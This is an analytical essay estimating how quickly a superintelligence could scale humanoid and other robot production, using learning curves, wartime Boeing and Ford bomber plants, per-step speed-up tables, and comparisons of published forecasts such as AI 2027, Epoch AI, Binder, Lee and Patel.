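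The commenter replied with a thought experiment in which wealthy parents pay a group of ten-year-olds to make robots. It seems wrong that the children would simply need ten times as many robots as Tesla to reach the same cost. Davidson agreed that they might never get a robot to work, or might get stuck at a very high price. But he took this to mean that the children's curve had hit a ceiling, and that a superintelligence would continue along the same curve past the human ceiling. This differs from claiming that the superintelligence's curve is steeper throughout.

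A better argument for extreme ratios is that good theory can replace a huge number of trials. Modern engineers can design a rope bridge that carries the required weight on the first attempt, while builders without physics or precise measurements might have needed a thousand failed attempts. Davidson accepted the point and suggested that superintelligence might find new ways of developing technology that improve on today's methods as much as science improved on trial and error. It might then learn 10,000 times as much from each unit produced. If cost falls 20 percent per doubling, such a gain would cut it to about 5 percent of what it would otherwise be. Davidson conceded that a gradual gain would look more like a steeper learning curve.

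A permanently steeper learning curve and a large gain that arrives gradually differ little in practice over a ramp of ten doublings. The distinction matters more for forecasts of the period afterwards, when the number of robots might double another ten or twenty times.

There is some evidence that slopes depend on who runs the factory. Lafond and colleagues cite a 1945 study of American shipbuilding in which the rate of cost reduction varied more between yards than between types of ship within a yard. Better management could explain this, but so could better equipment or easier hiring. Davidson would expect such differences to disappear over enough doublings, and a few years of wartime output is too little to test that.

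Lafond and colleagues also mention a theory that could explain a steeper slope. If engineers improve a product by trial and error, and each part affects many others, a change to one part helps only when several other parts change with it. Complex designs therefore improve slowly. A superintelligence could design a robot whose parts depend less on each other, or work out many matching changes together. Either would make the curve steeper without anyone learning more from each robot. This seems less relevant to copies of existing robots than to new designs, since a copy would keep the original's dependencies.

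### Does a cheaper robot mean a faster ramp?

A lower unit cost often does not shorten a ramp. Suppose the cost of a robot falls from $100,000 to $48,000, but gear makers can supply enough gears for only 500,000 robots a year. The company saves $26 billion a year but still makes only 500,000 robots. Money is also hardly a constraint in *AI 2027*.

Learning does shorten a ramp when it raises the output of whatever is scarce. At Boeing, the scarce resource was floor space. By Little's law, a plant's monthly output is the number of planes on its floor divided by the months each one spends there. Planes spent an average of 1.48 months in the Seattle plant in late 1942 and 0.48 months in 1944. With the same number on the floor, that change alone would triple output. Boeing had planned the plant for 75 planes a month, but the plant delivered 362 in March 1944. Adding that capacity by building would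 have taken almost four more plants of the original size.

Workers were scarce too. The number of direct workers peaked in February 1942 and then stayed around 17,000, so most of the growth in output had to come from fewer hours per plane. A ninefold fall in hours per plane lets the same workforce make nine times as many planes, if the supply of materials keeps up.

Boeing's record suggests how much time faster learning might save. Most of the equipment for mass production was in place by May 1942, but the plant took another 22 months to reach its peak. Boeing had made perhaps 6,000 of the production version by August 1944, when labour per plane was lowest. Wright's law implies that if Boeing had learned ten times as much from each plane, it would have needed to make only about 600 to reach the same labour figure. It passed 600 in the summer of 1942, about two years earlier.

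Two years is probably too generous. If Boeing learned mainly by raising the rate, as Mishina believes, it couldn't have learned all this from the first 600 planes, which it made at 100 a month or fewer. Engines and other parts would also have had to arrive much sooner. Still, when a plant has its machines and workers but needs almost two years to use them properly, a superintelligence could help more than at almost any other stage of a ramp. A speed-up factor of three or more seems plausible for this period, compared with perhaps two for construction.

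Not every plant has such a long period of learning. Mishina thinks Ford's Willow Run was different because Ford had put most of the knowledge into its tools before production began. The plant then spent a long time getting the details right, but he regards this as adjustment to a fixed design that left no further progress to make once it worked. Boeing used a more flexible system and delivered its first production planes 14 months after the Army's letter of intent in July 1940. It was making 100 a month after 24 months. A superintelligence that could design the tools correctly the first time would get more from Ford's approach than Ford did, but one that expected surprises might prefer Boeing's.

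Cost matters much more once robots do most of the work of making robots. Forethought assumes that if robots become twice as easy to make, their number grows twice as fast. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, and the doubling time then falls in proportion to cost. If cost falls 20 percent with each doubling, ten doublings take 54 months, compared with 120 if cost never fell.

| Learning | Time for ten doublings |
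|---|---|
| None | 120 months |
| 20% per doubling | 54 months |
| One-time tenfold gain, then 20% | 26 months |
| 35% per doubling | 34 months |

The one-time gain saves more time than the steeper curve because it speeds up all the early doublings, which take longest. The steeper curve still ends with much cheaper robots. The calculation applies only if the cost of everything falls together, including factories and machine tools. It doesn't describe the start of a ramp, when people are still doing the physical work.

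### Company records and shop-floor knowledge

Kokotajlo imagined a superintelligence spending a week studying two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Boston Dynamics, Ford and SpaceX. It would then need far less on-the-job experience than people do, so it would start well down the Wright's law curve. If the data were worth as much as making another 180,000 robots, a company that had already made 20,000 would have ten times its previous experience. Its cost per robot would fall to 48 percent of the previous level, as in Davidson's example, before it made any more robots.

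People learn less from old records than they could, partly because nobody has time to read them all. A large manufacturer may have millions of inspection results, repair notes and supplier complaints, and a fault in one plant may match a fault that another plant fixed years earlier. A superintelligence could read everything and find such matches. It could also notice waste that people have grown used to. During the war, managers at other bomber plants discovered that some parts were travelling more than a mile between work stations only 50 feet apart. A superintelligence with a model of the factory and a list of part movements would have found this in seconds.

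Much of what people know about making things is never recorded, as Ford found with Consolidated's drawings. When Boeing started making a newer bomber at other plants, it sent a core of experienced staff along with the engineering documents, presumably because it didn't think the documents were enough.

Records can also be misleading. A tooling manager at Boeing described a worker whose regular machine broke down. To stay on schedule, the worker used a hand tool instead, and the parts didn't fit properly further down the line. A production log might show that the parts were finished on time and that assembly was slow the following week, with nothing to connect the two. A superintelligence might suspect a connection, but it would need to measure the parts or ask the worker to be sure.

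The Seattle plant improved even with so many new workers, which shows that a factory can preserve knowledge when individuals leave. But an AI might not be able to download that knowledge. Some of it is in the shape of a jig, the position of a parts bin or a habit that supervisors teach newcomers without writing it down. An AI company that buys a working plant gets all of this, along with the people who can explain it, but loses some of it when it strips out the old line to make robots.

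Most existing data also come from different products. Benkard found that only some of an aircraft maker's experience carried over to a new model, and a humanoid robot differs more from a car than one airliner does from another. Carmakers know a great deal about welding, motors and managing suppliers but little about how a robot's fingers wear out, and no analysis of their records could reveal wear that nobody has observed.

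Forethought points out that data on physical tasks are expensive to gather, while office work is already recorded in documents. A superintelligence could start collecting the missing data on its first day by interviewing foremen, putting cameras at every work station and measuring parts as they moved down the line. It could do this while builders refitted the plant, so the work needn't delay the ramp. The worst gaps in the data would be in skills that workers can't describe, such as how hard to press a seal into place. Learning those would take repeated attempts with real parts.

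## What ramp time results when each step gets its own factor?

Suppose a company has a working robot, owns enough car plants to convert, and wants to make a million robots a month. With people in charge, it might need 36 months, the time Willow Run took to go from groundbreaking to building a bomber an hour. Evidence from other ramps suggests how to divide those months among the steps.

Design takes six months. It includes adapting the prototype for factory production and planning the lines, and ends when buyers can place orders. Ford spent four months on the B-24's drawings alone. Conversion takes ten months, as the union president at Louisville expected. Procurement takes 12 months because machines spend four months in a queue, six in production and two in transit. Commissioning then takes six months, and growth to full rate takes another 12.

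The final 18 months are a slightly optimistic estimate, since Willow Run needed 19 to 22 months after its first bomber, and they may be too optimistic for a humanoid. A commenter on Todd's post argued that estimates based on the weight of cars and robots need a large adjustment, because a robot has more distinct motors and joints than a car.

Conversion and procurement happen at the same time, so only the longer one counts:

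total = design + the longer of conversion and procurement + commissioning + growth

With people in charge, the steps take 6 + 12 + 6 + 12 = 36 months. As in Alexander's version, all the plants convert at once.

The speed-up factors below are judgements. The evidence for each step limits them, but nobody has measured any of them.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
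| Design | 3 | 10 | 25 | Nearly all of it is thinking, but somebody has to build and test prototypes |
| Conversion | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | Extra shifts and prefabrication help; demolition, concrete and crowding still take time |
| Procurement | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | Better ordering removes waste, but toolmakers have limited capacity |
| Commissioning | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | Simulation finds many faults early; others appear only on the real line |
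| Growth to full rate | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | Faster learning gets more out of each plant, if parts makers can keep up |

The high factor for design cuts six months to about a week, the time Kokotajlo imagined a superintelligence would need to plan the refit. The low factor for commissioning is close to the 1.4 that Audi may have achieved with simulations.

Some people would give the physical steps a much higher speed-up factor. A footnote in *AI 2027* cites Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that Musk built Colossus, the Memphis data centre, in about a tenth of the normal time. Kokotajlo and colleagues take this "with a massive grain of salt" and say they would have projected much faster growth if they had taken it at face value. Their caution seems right, since a data centre has no production line to test.

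Dividing each step by its own factor gives these times in months:

| Step | Human-run | Low factors | Middle factors | High factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 6 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Conversion (during procurement) | 10 | 6.7 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Procurement | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Commissioning | 6 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Growth to full rate | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2.4 |
| **Total, allowing for overlap** | **36** | **22** | **13** | **7.8** |
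| **Overall speed-up factor** | **1** | **1.6** | **2.8** | **4.6** |

The middle result of 13 months is close to Alexander's one year, and the speed-up it implies is close to his factor of three. Appendix Q's factor of five would give 7.2 months, which is slightly shorter than the ramp time with every factor at its high value, so five is optimistic for this ramp but not absurd.

The ending of *AI 2027* in which the company slows down allows only four or five months for the ramp. Even the high factors don't shorten a 36-month ramp that much. They come close with a 24-month ramp, which they reduce to 5.2 months (24 ÷ 4.6). The wartime record of Eastern Aircraft suggests 24 months for converting a plant to a simpler product. So that ending requires a short base case as well as high factors at every step.

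More overlap would shorten the ramp a little. If engineers could do half of the commissioning on machines that arrived early, the middle total would fall from 13 months to 11.8.

How the 36 months divide among the steps is also uncertain, but it changes the total only modestly. The middle total is 11.6 months with 12 months of design and six of growth, and 13.7 months with three months of design and 15 of growth.

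### Growth to full rate matters most

The next table changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Step changed | Total with its low factor | Total with its high factor | Difference in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 14.4 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| Conversion | 13.7 | 13.0 | 0.7 |
| Procurement | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Commissioning | 14.6 | 11.8 | 2.8 |
| Growth to full rate | 17.0 | 11.4 | 5.6 |

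The factor for growth to full rate affects the total ramp time most. If that step gets its low factor while every other step gets its high one, the ramp still takes 13.4 months, eight of them for the plants to reach full output. That is slightly longer than the middle case.

Speeding up conversion shortens the ramp least, because the line can't start until its machines arrive. So forecasters who argue about how fast a car plant could be gutted and refitted are probably arguing about the wrong step, unless they also expect the machines to arrive early.

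The middle factor of three for growth assumes that parts makers can keep up, which is the weakest part of the calculation. If all the robots were humanoids, the 24-fold growth needed in the scarcest gears would be near the upper end of what Epoch AI considers plausible in three years with people in charge. Epoch also expects parts shortages to ease only after the first year or so, which leaves about two years for the growth.

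Growing 24-fold in two years means doubling every 5.2 months. A better robot design could reduce the growth needed to sevenfold, which takes 14.7 months at that pace. Adding the first year's delay gives about 27 months. To finish the ramp in 13 months, the parts makers would have to go twice as fast, even with the better design.

Doubling the parts makers' speed seems possible, given how badly people have managed past shortages. But if the parts makers couldn't speed up at all, the ramp would take 27 months however well the robot plants performed, and the overall factor would be only 1.3.

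### What the published estimates count

The published forecasts range from one year to twenty, but they differ in their starting points and in what they measure.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He assumes human-level AI but no superintelligence and no new technology.

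In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could maintain and expand itself if every human died. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who has long written about robots and self-driving cars.

| Estimate | Who directs the work | Clock starts | What it counts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Superintelligence | When superintelligence turns to making robots | Output of a million robots of all kinds a month | About 1 year |
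| Epoch AI | People | Sudden jump in demand | Output of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year | 3 years |
| Binder | Human-level AI | Arrival of human-level AI | Output of tens of millions of robots | "A few years" |
| Todd | People | When robots become capable enough | Output of a billion robots a year | 5 years, or much longer |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | People | Working prototype with human abilities | 100 million to a billion practical robots | 10 to 20 years |
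| Patel | Superintelligence | Superintelligence exists, early 2028 | A robot economy that could carry on without people | About 12 years |
| Forethought | AI | Full automation of physical work | One doubling of the number of robots | About 1 year |
| Binder | Human-level AI | Full automation of production | One doubling of physical output | About 1 year |

### One year against three

*AI 2027* and Epoch are the easiest pair to compare because both target roughly ten million robots a year and start around the beginning of 2028. Epoch supposes that demand jumps at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year, and asks what rate they could reach by the end of 2030.

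The table extends each of Epoch's answers at a steady growth rate to find when output would reach 12 million a year, or a million a month. *AI 2027* allows one year for this, so the number of years in the last column is also the speed-up factor it implies.

| Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 | Epoch's assessment | Years to 12 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | Low end of what is clearly achievable | 6.1 |
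| 3 million | High end of what is clearly achievable | 4.5 |
| 5 million | Low end of what looks plausible | 3.8 |
| 10 million | High end of what looks plausible | 3.1 |
| 15 million | Things would have to go unusually well | 2.8 |
| 30 million | Top of the range based on past demand shocks | 2.5 |

Epoch's plausible range therefore implies a factor of 3.1 to 3.8, somewhat above the middle result of 2.8. Dividing Epoch's times by 2.8 would give a ramp of 14 to 17 months. Growth wouldn't be steady, since Epoch expects factories to spend much of 2028 adding capacity, but the answer for the plausible range changes little even if nearly all the growth comes in the last two years.

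This comparison wrongly treats every robot in *AI 2027* as a humanoid. Many of the scenario's robots are immobile and closer to new machine tools, and others are military drones. The world already makes about 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots a year, and most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. If those count, factories passed a million robots a month long ago, so meeting the forecast requires no speed-up.

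The ramp time depends heavily on the mix of robot types. Epoch's central estimate is that, without superintelligence, factories could be making 8 to 15 million four-legged robots a year by the end of 2030. A company that wanted 12 million legged robots of any kind might therefore get them in three years. It couldn't simply add this to the humanoid figure, because both kinds of robot need the same scarce gears.

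Epoch's report also deliberately leaves out superintelligent direction and mostly sets aside robots that build more robots. *AI 2027* includes both, so the implied factor shouldn't be attributed entirely to better planning. Robots probably contribute little in the first year, though, since few exist until the year is nearly over.

The gap looks smaller against Binder's estimate. He expects robot output to go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years of human-level AI. If "a few" means three, reaching 12 million in one year would require a ramp less than three times as fast as the one he expects. But his estimate starts from an AI that can already do all desk work, so it already includes some of the speed-up that *AI 2027* attributes to superintelligence.

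Alexander and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the one-year estimate, don't hold it with the same confidence. Alexander told Patel that he saw only about a 20 percent chance of things going as fast as they do in the scenario, and that the speed was Kokotajlo's estimate, not his own median. Kokotajlo said in the same conversation that it might take several years, or less than one.

### Doubling every year

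Binder gets his doubling time from input-output tables, in which the American government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. Today, a country that doubled its number of factories would have nobody to staff the new ones. If factories could also make the workers, output could go straight into making more factories.

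With only one industry, the fastest possible growth rate would be:

growth rate = (1 − a) ÷ b

Here a is the share of output that production uses up, and b is the amount of plant and equipment needed per unit of yearly output. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.7, the economy grows at 71 percent a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in just under a year. Binder does the equivalent calculation for all 402 industries and finds that output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. If half the output went to consumers instead, doubling would take 20 months.

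Forethought reaches a similar figure by a rougher method. American manufacturing adds about half as much value each year as its physical capital is worth, so in principle it could replace itself in two years. Forethought allows for a two- to fourfold gain from AI direction, which shortens this to six to twelve months. It also estimates that a $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, or in one to two years when building the extra factories is included.

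*AI 2027* also uses about a year, so the sources mostly agree on this stage. The exception is the end of Forethought's appendix, which calls the doubling time "on the order of a few years", slower than Forethought's own calculations suggest. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kokotajlo and colleagues say they basically agree with Forethought's earlier work on the subject, and Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest its main method.

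A yearly doubling is almost no help in estimating the first ramp. Factories made 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and if output doubled every year from there, it would take nine and a half years to reach 12 million. The first ramp can go much faster because it takes plants, machines and workers from the rest of the economy. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for them, which works for robots but not for industries that are already large. In his model, electricity output takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

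### Long estimates and distant finish lines

Lee gives 10 to 20 years for going from a capable robot to something like a billion robots, while Todd gives five. Neither assumes superintelligence, so their disagreement is largely about how fast the ramp goes in the base case. A forecaster who chose Lee's figure instead of Todd's would divide a number two to four times larger.

Much of the gap between Lee and *AI 2027* comes from their different endpoints. Suppose people needed three and a half years to reach 12 million robots a year, and output then doubled every year. The total number of robots made would pass 100 million after a little over six years and a billion after a little over nine. Nine years is most of the way to the lower end of Lee's range, even without pessimistic assumptions about factories.

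Lee's remaining pessimism is mainly about keeping robots working. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, and they seemed to work well. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He can't say exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of repairs, human help and thin profit margins. He says a humanoid whose elbow motor fails after a week would not be worth buying, however many the factory could make.

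This is good evidence about an ordinary market but weaker evidence about an arms race, in which governments would buy robots that no delivery company could afford to run. But frequent breakdowns would be a problem even in an arms race, because repairs take labor and scarce parts.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about where to start the clock. Lee thinks today's humanoids are far from the prototype he has in mind, mostly because of their hands, durability and energy use. Cotra thinks the bodies may be good enough and that the main thing missing is intelligence. If so, superintelligence would supply it at once. She thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself within ten years, while Lee's median is 50 years. Those figures run from the day of the debate and include the wait for better AI, so they aren't directly comparable with a one-year ramp.

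Lee's long timeline doesn't rule out such a ramp. He accepts that AI could in principle run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. The first factories in *AI 2027* work roughly this way. Lee thinks the arrangement would need tens of millions of people, and he hopes they wouldn't accept it.

Patel and Kokotajlo come closest to disagreeing only about speed. Patel accepted Kokotajlo's premises of an army of superintelligences in early 2028 and a president eager to use them, and guessed that a self-sufficient robot economy would arrive in 2040. He said he would need to work through the numbers. His date implies 12 years, though Kokotajlo described the disagreement as ten years versus his own estimate of one.

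The comparison overstates the gap. In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, but people realise they are obsolete only around the end of 2029, when a few industries still trade with the robot economy. By those dates, the milestone takes about two years, so Patel's timeline is six times as long rather than ten or twelve. Neither *AI 2027* nor Patel gives the time people would take to build such an economy without superintelligence, so we can't tell how much of the sixfold gap comes from the speed-up factor and how much from the base case.
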